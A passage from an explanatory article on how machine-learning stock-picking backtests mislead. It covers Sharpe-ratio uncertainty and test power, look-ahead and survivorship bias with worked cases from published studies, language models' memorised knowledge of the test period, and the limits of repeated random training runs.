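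Li suggests a gap equal to the label period plus two to three times the span over which the data's own correlations fade. In the example, purging and a one-month embargo remove only five of the 174 dates outside the test block. But with three-year labels and a three-year test block in the middle of the history, purging alone would remove 70 of the 144 months outside that block.

A walk-forward test has no training rows after the test block, so it needs a gap only before that block. A trader at the end of January couldn't train on the November and December rows, because their labels were not yet complete. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* gives another reason for its 20-day gap, which is that its features look back up to 20 days, so without a gap the inputs of the first test days would overlap the last training days. This overlap alone is not look-ahead, since a live trader would have the same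 inputs, but the gap also keeps out unfinished labels that span up to 20 days. The invented classifier's original quarterly rows need no purging in a walk-forward test, because each label ends just as the next one begins.

### How uncertain a Sharpe ratio is

A test can meet all of these conditions and still be too short. The earlier formula, t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(years of data), implies that a measured annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√years. The 95% interval is therefore:

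measured ratio ± 1.96/√(years of data)

After one year the interval is about ±2, so a measured ratio of 1 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from −1 to 3. The interval is about ±1.4 for the 500 test days in *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* and about ±0.6 for the eleven years in *AlphaZeroBeta*.

The ratio for the invented classifier's margin over the index was 0.5 over five years, which gives an interval from −0.38 to 1.38. The margin had a standard deviation of 8% a year, so the true margin could be anywhere from −3 to +11 percentage points a year.

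Now suppose that the true ratio is 0.5. The expected t-statistic is 0.5 × √years, which reaches 2 only after 16 years. Even then, luck pushes the measured t-statistic below the threshold about half of the time. The chance that a test detects skill that exists is called its power:

| Years of test data | 95% interval | Average t if the true ratio is 0.5 | Power (chance of t above 1.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
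| 1 | ±1.96 | 0.5 | 7% |
| 5 | ±0.88 | 1.1 | 20% |
| 10 | ±0.62 | 1.6 | 35% |
| 16 | ±0.49 | 2.0 | 52% |
| 32 | ±0.35 | 2.8 | 81% |

Low power also makes significant results less reliable. A model with no skill has a 2.5% chance of a t-statistic above 1.96. Suppose one candidate model in ten has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and the rest have no skill. Among the models that pass a one-year test, only about 24% have skill, compared with about 70% after a 16-year test. Short tests also overstate the skill of the models that pass. Over five years, a measured ratio must be at least 0.88 to be significant, which overstates a true ratio of 0.5 by at least three quarters. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists ignoring a test's power among five common errors, along with reading a p-value as the probability that an investment works.

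A high ratio takes much less time to distinguish from chance. The version of Chen and colleagues' chart-matching portfolio weighted toward larger companies had a ratio of 2.38 over 25 years, with an interval of roughly ±0.4. Chance variation in returns can't plausibly explain that result. The remaining doubts are about trading costs, leaked information and the number of models tried.

The simple interval is somewhat too narrow for real returns, especially in short tests. Nikolopoulos notes that with 252 days of data, the t-statistic takes extreme values more often than the normal distribution implies, so the test rejects the null hypothesis too often even after a standard correction for correlated returns. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026) derive a standard error that allows for alternating calm and turbulent periods and for extreme moves in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under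 Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*.

### The minimum track record length

The same reasoning can run in reverse, from a measured ratio to the length of record that would make it convincing. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, worked out this minimum track record length, the number of observations needed to conclude with a given confidence that the true ratio exceeds a threshold:

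minimum length = 1 + [1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²] × [z/(SR − SR*)]²

SR is the measured ratio per period (per day or month, not annualized), SR* is the threshold, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The skewness γ₃ is negative when large losses are more extreme than large gains. The kurtosis γ₄ is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both lengthen the record required. López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, tabulates the results in years for a threshold of zero:

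| Measured annual Sharpe ratio | Daily returns, normal | Monthly returns, skewness −0.72, kurtosis 5.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

A higher threshold requires a longer record. Showing that a measured ratio of 2 is above 1 takes 2.7 years in the normal case and 5.0 years in the skewed one. López de Prado also describes a fund with a ratio of 1.59 over two years of monthly returns that include some very large losses. If its returns were normal, the confidence that the true ratio is above zero would be 98.2%. With the actual skewness and kurtosis it is 91.3%, and a third year with the same statistics would raise it to 95.3%. An index of technology hedge funds with a ratio of 0.23 would need a 50-year record.

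With a margin ratio of 0.5, the invented classifier needs a test of about 10.8 years, more than twice the length of the one it had. This is shorter than the 16 years above because the minimum length uses a one-sided threshold of 1.645 instead of 2. It also takes the measured ratio as given. In about half of all 10.8-year tests, a model with a true ratio of 0.5 would measure below 0.5 and therefore fail the requirement. The minimum length is thus a condition for believing a good result, and a test must run longer to detect skill reliably. Santoni and colleagues point out that the formula also ignores how many strategies the builder tried, which a separate measure, the minimum backtest length, takes into account.

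### Why more rows do not replace more years

Measuring returns more often barely shortens the test. If returns are normally distributed, a measured Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 10.8 years of daily data or 11.0 years of monthly data. Daily data has more observations, but each contains a proportionally smaller part of the average return, so the precision of the estimated average depends almost entirely on the number of years covered. Trading more often does shorten the test if the model makes new, largely independent bets every day, because its gains average out faster and its Sharpe ratio rises.

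Adding stocks to each quarter doesn't help much either, because the same news affects many of them. Suppose a classifier favors cheap companies. Data on 3,000 stocks can show quite precisely whether cheap companies did well in one quarter, but that is only one observation. Testing whether they tend to do well takes many quarters.

Holding more stocks would help the invented classifier only a little. Its margin over the index has a standard deviation of 4% a quarter. If each stock has 15% of individual noise, independent of the others, the 50 picks together contribute about 2.1% of noise, and the portfolio's shared movements contribute 3.4%. (Independent sources of noise combine by their squares.) Spreading the same edge over thousands of stocks would almost eliminate the 2.1% but leave the 3.4%, so the expected t-statistic would reach 2 after about 11.5 years instead of 16.

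The test years also need to differ from each other. Li shows that no analysis of the test results can distinguish between two possible markets that behave identically during the test period but differently outside it. If a classifier was tested only while share prices were rising, its performance in a falling market is unknown, however many stocks and days the test included.

### What an insignificant result leaves open

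The invented classifier's t-statistic of 1.1 doesn't rule out skill, because a model with a true margin ratio of 0.5 would fail to reach significance in four out of five tests of this length. Showalter and Gropp found that none of their five algorithms consistently beat the market. That is evidence against large, steady gains in their data, but a small edge could likewise have gone undetected.

To show that a model has no useful skill, a researcher has to say how large a gain would be useful and run a test long enough to rule that gain out. Suppose a classifier's margin over the index averaged exactly zero, again with a standard deviation of 8% a year. It would take about 15 years for the top of the 95% interval to fall below four percentage points a year, and about 246 years for it to fall below one point.

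## How information from the future gets into a backtest

Look-ahead bias is the use of information that was not available on the date of the simulated decision. It is rarely deliberate and usually comes from a database, formula or line of code that includes later data. A longer test does not remove the bias, because leaked information keeps raising the t-statistic as the test gets longer, just as skill would.

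### Accounts that arrive late or change later

In 1968 the accounting researchers Ray Ball and Philip Brown sorted companies by whether their annual earnings were good or bad news, and tracked their share returns from a year before the announcement. The textbook chapter *Ball and Brown (1968)* points out that no investor could have held these portfolios, because the earnings used to sort the companies are not reliably available until the month of the announcement or later. This doesn't matter for testing whether earnings and share prices are related, but a trading backtest that forms portfolios the same way measures the profits of an investor who knew the earnings up to a year before they were announced. Returns kept drifting in the same direction after the announcement, and an investor could have traded on that drift.

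A reporting lag, like the three months that Wolff and Echterling applied, corrects for late accounts but not for restated ones. Suppose a company reports a profit of 7% of its market value in May, then cuts the figure to 3% a year later because it had booked some sales too early. If the database keeps only the latest figure, the classifier uses 3% at the end of June in the first year and avoids a stock that investors still think is cheap. When the restatement comes out and the price falls, the backtest counts avoiding the stock as a good decision.

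The remedy is a point-in-time database, which stores every figure with the date it became public. Economic statistics need the same treatment, because governments revise them. *Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) uses economic growth and unemployment to help forecast company earnings, and takes those figures from a real-time data set kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

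### Companies that disappeared

Survivorship bias comes from testing only on companies or funds that still existed at the end of the period. Suppose 500 companies were in the index at the start of year 11. Over the next five years, 50 of them collapsed and lost an average of 60%, while the other 450 gained an average of 50%. The whole group gained 39%, or 6.8% a year, and the survivors gained 8.4% a year. If the builder downloads price histories for only the 450 survivors, even random picks will beat the original group by an average of 1.6 percentage points a year.

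A trained model can make survivorship bias worse. Some companies with heavy debts and falling prices go bankrupt, and others recover. If the bankrupt ones are missing from the training data, the model learns that distressed companies usually recover, and the backtest buys their stocks. Deleting rows that lack a label causes the same problem on a smaller scale. A company that leaves the stock exchange halfway through a quarter has no three-month return, so this routine cleaning step removes the rows in which something drastic happened.

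Funds disappear too, usually after poor results. CXO Advisory's *Evidence-based investing research* notes that the index provider S&P counts discontinued funds for this reason in its SPIVA scorecards, which compare active funds with indices.

### Scaling with averages from the whole history

How much future information a full-sample average leaks depends on what the builder averages. Subtracting each company's own fifteen-year average from its share price reveals a lot about that stock, while subtracting one overall average from every company's profit ratio reveals very little about any particular stock.

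Suppose shares in companies D and E both cost $50 in the middle of the fifteen-year history. D's shares averaged $80 over the full period and E's averaged $30, with a standard deviation of $20 for both, so D's scaled price is −1.5 and E's is +1. D's scaled price is low partly because its shares rose afterward, so a model that buys stocks with low scaled prices will seem to forecast well.

Suppose the logarithm of each share price, relative to the index, moves up or down at random every quarter, so nobody can predict it. A rule that expects every stock below its own fifteen-year average to beat the index will still be right about 57% of the time halfway through the history and about 54% of the time at the start of year 11. Its advantage disappears only at the end of year 15, when the average contains no more future prices. The invented classifier was right 52% of the time. Scaling each price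 using only data up to its own date removes the rule's advantage.

### A one-month error in a mutual-fund study

Some leaks come from a single wrong date in the code. DeMiguel, Gil-Bazo and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning and fund characteristics help to select mutual funds*, trained models to predict which US mutual funds would earn a positive alpha. The models choose funds instead of stocks, but the backtest works the same way. It used monthly data from 1980 to 2020 on 17 fund characteristics, including several measures of past performance and of how active the fund was. The first models trained on ten years of data. The simulated investor put equal amounts into the tenth of funds with the highest predicted alpha and held them for twelve months. The models were retrained each year on all the data up to then.

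A random forest earned an alpha of 2.69% a year after all costs. Gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, earned 2.36%. Linear models earned 1.09% and 1.21%, neither statistically different from zero, and an equal-weighted portfolio of all funds earned −0.22%. DeMiguel and colleagues concluded that investors with sophisticated prediction methods can benefit from active funds.

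They also published their code. Fausch, Frigg and colleagues reran it for a 2025 paper, *Does machine learning really help to select mutual funds with positive alpha?*, and found the error. In *Machine Learning and Fund Characteristics Help to Select Mutual Funds* (2026), Santos, DeMiguel and colleagues attached a notice to the code that identifies the exact lines. The function that computes portfolio returns updates the portfolio's weights with the fund returns of month r+1 when it should use those of month r.

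Updating the weights is correct, because a fund that gains more than the rest of the portfolio in January makes up a larger share of it in February. The faulty code instead gave February's winners a larger share during February. Suppose a portfolio holds equal amounts in two funds, and in one month one gains 4% and the other loses 4%. The true return is zero, but the faulty code changes the weights to 52% and 48% before calculating the month's return, which produces a gain of 0.16%.

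That gain is the variance of the funds' returns in the month (0.04² = 0.0016), and it appears whether or not anyone chose the funds well. If the standard deviation of returns across funds is 3.4 percentage points a month, the error adds about 1.4 points a year. The correction lowered the alphas of the two best methods by about that much, 1.37 and 1.42 points, according to Firstlinks' *AI can’t pick winning funds, but it can help you avoid losers*. That leaves about 1.0% for gradient boosting and 1.3% for the random forest. IFA, an advisory firm that recommends index funds, gives t-statistics of 1.14 and 1.29 for them, so neither alpha remains significant.

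Santos and colleagues report that the long-short alpha remained significant after the correction, and the mechanism also helps explain why. A long-short portfolio of funds subtracts the return of the worst-ranked funds from that of the best-ranked ones. The error raises both returns by similar amounts, so most of it cancels out. According to the notice, the code for the equal-weighted and asset-weighted portfolios of all funds contained the same faulty line, so the backtest overstated the returns of these benchmarks as well.

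Fausch and colleagues also found a smaller survivorship bias, and repeated the analysis on new data from 1980 to 2024. None of their methods chose a long-only portfolio with a significant positive alpha. The models did identify bad funds, with the worst-ranked tenth having alphas of about −2% to −3% a year. Long-short portfolios earned 3.00% to 3.05% with the tree-based methods and 3.58% with a linear one. Almost all of that came from the funds sold short, but investors have no practical way to short ordinary mutual funds, so they can use the finding only to avoid the worst ones.

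The original researchers accepted the correction. In a June 2026 corrigendum, they say they can restore the long-only result by training on quarterly instead of annual data, searching more thoroughly for the model's settings, and rebalancing every quarter. Each change is sensible, and more frequent data may well help the models. But the researchers made the changes after learning that the original design had failed, and IFA reports that they used the same data. Data from after 2020 would provide a cleaner test of the new design, as would a replication by another team.

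Researchers can look for errors of this kind by changing only the timing. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) presents a "one-switch" benchmark for leakage at the moment of decision. A similar, simple check is to delay every input by one period and rerun the backtest. If a strategy that trades on annual accounts loses most of its profit after a one-day delay, it probably depended on a leak. The check is less informative for strategies that trade on yesterday's prices, because a real signal of that kind may also fade within a day.

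### The dispute over analysts' forecast errors

Financial analysts publish forecasts of companies' earnings per share. Van Binsbergen and colleagues trained a random forest to forecast these earnings from 67 financial ratios, past earnings, share prices, four economic statistics and the analysts' own forecasts. They subtracted the forest's forecast from the analysts' and divided the difference by the share price. A large positive result means that the analysts look too optimistic. If investors believe the analysts, they pay too much for such stocks, which then perform poorly. A strategy can profit by selling those stocks short and buying stocks whose analysts look too pessimistic.

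The strategy earned a monthly alpha of 1.54%, more than 18% a year, with a t-statistic of 5.84. Chance alone would almost never produce a result that strong. The study also took visible precautions against hindsight. It fixed the forest's settings using data from 1986 and trained the model on a moving window of recent data. It criticized an earlier linear model for using predictors that researchers had picked after seeing which ones worked. The paper calls its forecasts "out-of-sample by design".

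Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, traced the alpha to look-ahead bias. When they removed the bias, the alpha disappeared, and neither other machine-learning models nor combinations of them restored the predictability. Linear models forecast earnings as accurately as the random forest and made higher trading profits, which contradicts another claim in the original paper, that common linear models fail out-of-sample and forecast worse than analysts.

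The design, as van Binsbergen and colleagues describe it, is most exposed to look-ahead in the dates of its training answers. For forecasts up to one year ahead, they trained on "data from the most recent year". Take a company whose financial year ends in December and which reports its earnings early in February, and suppose the model trains at the end of June 2010:

| Forecast made at the end of | Earnings forecast | Company reports them in | Known in June 2010? |
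|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 to January 2010 | 2009 | February 2010 | Yes |
| February to May 2010 | 2010 | February 2011 | No |

If the window is based on the forecast date, all of these rows enter the training data. The label for the rows in the bottom line is then the company's 2010 earnings, which the model has to predict in June. Basing the window on the date the company reported would keep those rows out, and so would purging.

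The forest could exploit such rows even though its trees had little room to memorize individual companies. Each tree was at most seven splits deep and trained on only 1% of the observations. The forest could learn that analysts were too optimistic about the 2010 earnings of, say, small oil companies, and apply this to other small oil companies before any of them had reported. The timing of the labels is a weakness in the design as described, but it may not be the error that Zhang and colleagues corrected.

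*The Review of Financial Studies* published both papers. The working-paper version of van Binsbergen and colleagues' study was last revised in January 2023, almost three years before the critique was published, so it contains no reply. The study's other findings, such as that managers issue more shares when analysts are too optimistic, use the same earnings forecasts and would need checking with corrected ones.

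### Predictors known to work only in hindsight

A backtest can use only figures available on each date and still benefit from hindsight in its choice of features. In 2008, for example, researchers published evidence that companies whose assets grow quickly tend to have low returns afterward. A model trained on 1980s data can include asset growth using only numbers investors had at the time, but few of them would have singled it out from the thousands of ratios they could have computed. Model builders include it because it later turned out to predict returns, in years that often overlap with the test period.

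Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a “Universe” of signals*, measured how much this matters. They built more than 18,000 signals by systematically combining items from companies' financial statements, whether or not anyone had found the combination useful. They trained boosted regression trees, a form of gradient boosting, on these signals and tested long-short portfolios from 1987 to 2019. Gu, Kelly and Xiu had earlier used the same kind of model with predictors from the published literature:

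| Inputs and method | Equal-weighted: return per month | Equal-weighted: Sharpe ratio | Value-weighted: return per month | Value-weighted: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 signals, boosted trees (Li and colleagues) | 0.95% | 1.02 | 0.40% | 0.30 |
| Published predictors, boosted trees (Gu, Kelly and Xiu) | 2.14% | 1.73 | 0.99% | 0.81 |

The portfolios built without a curated list earned less than half as much as those built with one, under both equal and value (capitalization) weighting. Their returns were still statistically significant, with t-statistics of 6.63 and 2.34. The gap was similar for neural networks, which had equal-weighted Sharpe ratios of 0.74 to 1.16, compared with the 2.45 that Gu, Kelly and Xiu reported.

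To check that poor programming did not cause the gap, Li and colleagues ran their own models on two collections of published predictors. On one, the equal-weighted portfolios earned more than 3.5% a month, with Sharpe ratios of 2.21 to 2.81. On the other, boosted trees earned 5.14% a month, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.64. The models could produce high backtested returns, so the gap came from the list of inputs.

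The gap has two possible sources, and the comparison can't fully separate them. Researchers may have published these predictors because they happened to work in the years the backtest covers. They may also have had good economic reasons for preferring some ratios, in which case part of the gap reflects knowledge that a thoughtful investor could have had. Xuemin Yan, one of the paper's authors, blames look-ahead bias for the overstated returns of earlier studies, according to Croft in *Are Machine Learning Investment Returns Overstated?*. The paper puts more weight on the benefits of choosing inputs well. It also cites an estimate that publication bias inflates the returns of published predictors by about 12%, far too little to explain the gap alone.

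A simpler method got closer to the published results without a curated list. Every year, Li and colleagues ranked all the signals by the t-statistics of their past alphas, bought the portfolios of the best tenth of signals and sold short those of the worst tenth. This gave Sharpe ratios of 1.60 with equal weights and 1.17 with value weights, better than their machine-learning models on the same signals. The strategy used only past data at each date, but two of the same authors introduced this way of ranking signals in a 2017 study, after most of the test period was over. Choosing a method in hindsight leaks future information into a backtest, as choosing predictors in hindsight does, but the problem is milder. Li and colleagues mention a similar leak, that investors in the 1980s and 1990s may not have had the computers or algorithms to run the models.

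They found the same pattern with past prices. A model that used 119 past monthly returns for each stock, without anyone selecting the useful ones, had an equal-weighted Sharpe ratio of 1.04. An earlier study that used only the past 24 months reported 2.96.

Cen, Wanying and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Study on “Machine Learning from a ‘Universe’ of Signals”*, found a lower Sharpe ratio than the original study and no significant alpha. But they used 78 features instead of 18,000, and data from 1969 to 2018, so their result is weak evidence about whether the original result could be reproduced under its own design.

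### Language models that have read about the test period

Language models bring hindsight into a backtest even when every input has the right date. A model trained on text up to the end of 2023 has been trained on accounts of which stocks rose and fell in 2015. If a researcher gives it a 2015 news headline and asks whether the share price will rise, its answer may come from the headline or from its training data, and the backtest counts both as forecasts.

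A model can appear skilled in a backtest by remembering only a few outcomes. Suppose it remembers 40 stocks that beat the index and picks another 960 at random from a list in which half the stocks beat the index. On average, 480 of the random picks succeed, for a total of 520 successes out of 1,000, the same hit rate as the invented classifier's. The model's profits may look even better, because news coverage concentrates on companies whose shares rose or fell a lot, and a model is most likely to remember those companies.

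*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a way to measure this problem and applies it to Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B. One application covers 91,357 observations from stock news between January 2012 and December 2023. The model reads each headline and predicts the stock's direction as up, down or neutral. A separate query leaves out the headline and gives the model the date of the next trading day. The probabilities the model then assigns to "up" and "down" are added to give the lookahead propensity, a measure of how much the model may be drawing on memory of the outcome. If the headline predictions forecast returns better where this propensity is high, part of their apparent skill is probably memory.

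The paper also applies the test to company investment. The model uses earnings call transcripts to forecast a company's capital spending two quarters later. The in-sample window runs from 2006 to 2020, and the out-of-sample window runs from the third quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024. Even the earliest out-of-sample forecast is for spending in 2024, after the model's training text ends. But the out-of-sample window is short for a test of this kind, because its three quarters share much of the same economic news.

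Trading agents built on language models face the same objection. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) studies such agents around earnings announcements and bad news, and its title states its conclusion. The problem also affects forecasting models that learn from large collections of numerical series before anyone applies them to a particular market. If those collections include the test years, the model has already trained on the outcomes it is supposed to predict, or on something close to them. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) examines this look-ahead bias in pretrained forecasting models.

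Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't remove what it learned about later events, and the researcher can't check whether the model followed the instruction. Removing company names from the text helps only if the model can't identify the company from other details. For example, a headline about the recall of a particular phone identifies its maker even without the company's name.

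Testing only on dates after the training text ends is more reliable, but it leaves a short test period. A model whose training text ends in December 2023 had less than three years of test data by late 2026. Even after three years, the 95% interval around a measured Sharpe ratio is about ±1.1, and the test period starts over with each newer model. Live trading also keeps out future information, but it has the same limit.

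A longer test needs point-in-time language models, which train only on text from before a chosen date. A model limited to text from before 2010 could give an honest backtest for the years since. Repeating the walk-forward design with yearly retraining over ten years would take ten such models, and the early ones would have less text to learn from. The date limit also has to hold at every step. A web page first published in 2009 may contain a paragraph that someone added in 2015, and further training on examples written in 2025 can put back some of the hindsight. Because a model's label doesn't prove that the limit worked, researchers have begun to test it directly. Look-Ahead-Bench, a benchmark from 2026, measures look-ahead bias in point-in-time language models for finance.

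## What repeated random training runs do and do not show

Training a stock classifier usually involves some chance. The builder may train on a random part of the data, and a neural network starts from random weights. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so changing it gives a different run of the same procedure. Some researchers repeat a backtest many times and report that the strategy won every time. That is good evidence that the random choices made little difference, but weak evidence about anything that stayed the same in every run, which usually includes the test period.

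### One hundred runs on one test year

Arık, Eryılmaz and Goldberg (2014), in *Supervised classification-based stock prediction and portfolio optimization*, ran their classifier 100 times using data from 860 New York Stock Exchange companies with at least ten years of accounts. They collected 69 annual financial figures, such as total current assets and operating income, and kept the 52 with the fewest gaps as features.

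Each row of the data covered one company in one year and held 52 features for each of the previous five years, 260 numbers in all. The label recorded whether the stock beat the market in the three months after the company announced its latest accounts. The training set had 4,300 rows from five years of labels, and the test year was 2013.

The classifier was a support vector machine. This method treats each row as a point in space and looks for the boundary that separates the winners from the losers with the widest possible gap, while tolerating some points on the wrong side. Arık and colleagues used a version with a Gaussian kernel, which allows the boundary to curve. It gives a new stock *x* this score:

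score(x) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) + b

Each xᵢ is a training row, and yᵢ is +1 if that row was a winner and −1 if it was a loser. Training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant b, and σ controls how quickly a row's influence fades with distance. The model predicts that the stock will beat the market if the score is positive. Each training row moves the score toward its own label, and the rows that most resemble the new stock have the most influence.

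For each of the 100 runs, the researchers trained a model on a random 90% of the training rows and applied it to 2013. On average, the models correctly classified 58.8% of the stocks that beat the market and 57.9% of those that did not. An imbalance between winners and losers can't explain these figures, because a model that predicted that most stocks would lose to the market would do well on the losers and badly on the winners. Overall accuracy was above 56.2% in every run. A simulated portfolio with equal amounts in all the predicted winners beat the market in all 100 runs, by an average of about three percentage points over three months. A lead of that size every quarter would compound to more than 12% a year.

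Only the training subset changed from run to run. Two random 90% subsets of the same data share about 90% of their rows, so the 100 models were very similar. The researchers tested all of them on the same 860 stocks in the same year. Their ten years of data left room for only one test year, because each row needed five years of accounts and training used five years of labels. The researchers took the high accuracy in every run as a sign of "the robustness of the technique". The runs support that claim as far as the choice of training rows is concerned.

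### Market noise and training noise

Two kinds of luck affect a run's lead over the market. Market noise comes from what happened to share prices in the test period, and it is nearly the same for every run. Training noise comes from the random draws and differs between runs. If a researcher averages *k* runs, only the training noise shrinks:

variance of the average lead = (market noise)² + (training noise)²/k

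Both kinds of noise are standard deviations here. Suppose that market noise is three percentage points a quarter and training noise is one:

| Runs averaged | Uncertainty from training noise alone | Actual uncertainty of the average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 points | 3.16 points |
| 5 | 0.45 points | 3.03 points |
| 100 | 0.10 points | 3.00 points |

A three-point lead is only one standard error from zero once market noise is included, though it is 30 standard errors from zero if the calculation uses only the spread of the 100 runs. With these numbers, a model with no skill would beat the market in all 100 runs about one time in five, and lose to it in all 100 about as often. If the runs were independent, its chance of 100 wins would be one in 2¹⁰⁰. The 2014 study can't provide the actual figure for market noise, because its single test period gives only one draw of it.

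Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, write the same variance in terms of the correlation ρ between runs that share fixed elements:

variance of the average = V/k + (k − 1)/k × ρV

V is the variance of a single run. In the example V is 10 and ρ is 0.9, so 100 runs give about as much precision as 1.1 independent ones. The researchers measured the effect on five tasks in image recognition, language and biology. Drawing new data was the largest source of variation, and changing the starting weights usually caused less than half as much variance. When they changed only the starting weights, 100 runs estimated a model's performance no more precisely than about two fully independent repetitions.

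In *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo found a similar pattern. They trained several kinds of model 50 times with different seeds on fixed data, and then 50 times with a fixed seed on different random splits into training and test data. On a million home mortgages, a random forest's score for ranking risky loans varied by 0.0011 across seeds and 0.0181 across splits, about 16 times as much. The gap was smaller for neural networks, which have more random elements. In a data set on bicycle rentals, the same few splits gave the best results for every type of model. Some test sets were easier, so good results on them came from the data as much as from the model. Similarly, a favorable year in the stock market can improve the results of 100 versions of one classifier.

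### How much information 860 stocks contain

The 58% accuracy has this problem too, even though it rests on 860 predictions. Like the labels of the invented classifier, the predictions are not independent, and one event can make hundreds of them succeed together. If each prediction were an independent coin toss, the standard error of the accuracy would be 1.7 points, and 58% would be 4.7 standard errors above chance.

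Kolari and Pynnönen, in *Event-Study Methodology*, correct for this in studies of how share prices react to news. When *n* observations have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The effective sample is therefore:

effective number of stocks = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Very small correlations matter when *n* is large:

| Average correlation between correct predictions | Effective number of stocks | Distance of 58% accuracy from chance |
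|---|---|---|
| 0 | 860 | 4.7 standard errors |
| 0.005 | 162 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 1.5 |
| 0.02 | 47 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.7 |

The correlation of 0.05 is illustrative and may be too high for the 2014 study. Kolari and Pynnönen found a correlation of about 0.03 to 0.04 between the daily returns of companies in one industry, electronic equipment, after removing the market's movements. The correlation should be lower between companies in different industries. Correct predictions can also be less correlated than returns. If a model expects one bank to beat the market and another to trail it, news that lifts both banks makes one prediction right and the other wrong. But a model that takes the same view of most banks gets them right or wrong together.

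Ignoring the correlation can produce many false discoveries. According to Kolari and Pynnönen, with 100 companies and a correlation of 0.05, a test that should reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time does so more than 40% of the time. Their formula implies a rate of about 77% for 860 companies at the same correlation.

The timing of the accounts strengthens the 2014 study's result. The researchers report that announcements were spread almost evenly over the year, so the three-month periods of two companies often had no days in common. *Non-Parametric Statistic for Testing Cumulative Abnormal Stock Returns* (Pynnonen, 2022) shows that partial overlap reduces the correlation in proportion to the share of days in common. If the dates were perfectly even over one year, two three-month periods would overlap by 23% on average, and a correlation of 0.05 would fall to about 0.011. The effective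 sample would then be 79 stocks, and the accuracy would be 1.4 standard errors above chance. This is higher than 0.7 but still below the usual threshold of about 2.

The 100 runs measure how much accuracy depended on the training subset. The lowest accuracy was about two points below the average, which suggests a standard deviation of just under one point across runs. Chance variation in the test year would have a standard deviation of 1.7 points if the stocks were independent, 5.6 with an effective sample of 79, and 11 with an effective sample of 20. Averaging over more training subsets would not reduce this variation.

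### What every run had in common

The 100 runs also shared all the decisions that Arık and colleagues made before drawing the first subset. Any of these decisions could have raised the results of every run.

The researchers dropped companies that stopped trading because of bankruptcy or a takeover, which exposes the study to survivorship bias. They also dropped the 152 smallest companies. If they measured size at the end of the period, this step removed some companies because their share prices had fallen.

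They then compared four kinds of classifier and kept the support vector machine because its "prediction accuracy" was more than 3% higher than the others'. In their results, "prediction" means 2013 and "training" means the earlier years, so they apparently used the test year to choose the classifier. The rejected classifiers probably scored about 55% or less. The researchers also searched a grid of settings for the highest prediction accuracy, and they chose the amount of smoothing and the five-year windows from their own observations. If any of these choices depended on the 2013 results, the 58% is partly in-sample.

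The smoothing may have leaked later data directly into the features. Company accounts can jump from year to year, so the researchers smoothed each feature over time with a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of slow and fast waves. They kept the seven slowest of the ten waves. They appear to have smoothed the whole period from 2004 to 2013 at once. If so, the smoothed 2012 figure puts a weight of 0.63 on the real 2012 figure, 0.37 on 2011 and 0.15 on 2013, with smaller weights on other years. The model should have used no accounts later than 2012 for the test, and most companies would not have published their 2013 accounts until after the test months. This leak would be modest, but it would affect every feature in every run.

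It is also unclear which benchmark the portfolio beat. In the results, the researchers compare it with the average return of all their stocks. In the conclusion, they say it returned 3% more than the NYSE Composite, a capitalization-weighted index. The first comparison is fairer because the average covers the same surviving companies and is equally weighted, like the portfolio. If they used the index, part of the difference may have come from equal weighting and the exclusion of failed companies, which could also help a randomly picked portfolio beat the index.

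A researcher could include some of these choices in the repetition by selecting the classifier and its settings again in every run, using only the training years, but this takes much more computing time. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours for 100 runs with a new search for settings each time, compared with 21 hours for 100 runs that reused the settings from one search. The test year and the list of companies would still be the same in every run.

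### Eleven models in Tokyo

*Trained, Frozen, or Absent* shows how large both kinds of noise can be. It compares eleven models that rank 2,000 Tokyo stocks every day using 21 features based on past prices and trading volumes. Each model buys the 200 highest-ranked stocks and sells short the 200 lowest-ranked. The researchers trained every model with five seeds for each of four 125-day test blocks. The seed determined which 60,000 of about 190,000 training examples a model received and fixed the training software's random draws.

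Within a single block, the standard deviation of a model's Sharpe ratio across its five seeds ranged from 0.15 to 1.70. The largest gap between a model's best and worst seeds was 4.39, for LightGBM, a widely used version of gradient boosting. Over all 500 test days, the gap between the best and worst of the eleven models was 0.60. Comparing two of these models using one seed each over one block would therefore mostly have measured random variation between seeds.

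The choice of test block mattered even more. One block covers the 2020 recovery, and 51 of its 55 runs (eleven models with five seeds each) lost money. In another block, 52 of 55 made money. If the researchers had tested only on the second block, they could have reported that almost every run was profitable, for almost every kind of model. The 100 runs in the 2014 study may also have all agreed because of the period they were tested on.

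The researchers averaged the daily returns of each model's five seeds, as if an investor had divided the money equally among them. Over the 500 days, the averaged Sharpe ratios ranged from −0.50 to 0.11. The 95% interval for the best model, a transformer neural network, ran from −1.09 to 1.27, so averaging over seeds did not make up for the short test. Its deflated Sharpe ratio, the estimated probability that its true ratio is better than luck alone would produce in the best of 55 trials, was 0.17, below the 0.95 the researchers required.

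### An earlier claim with small error bars

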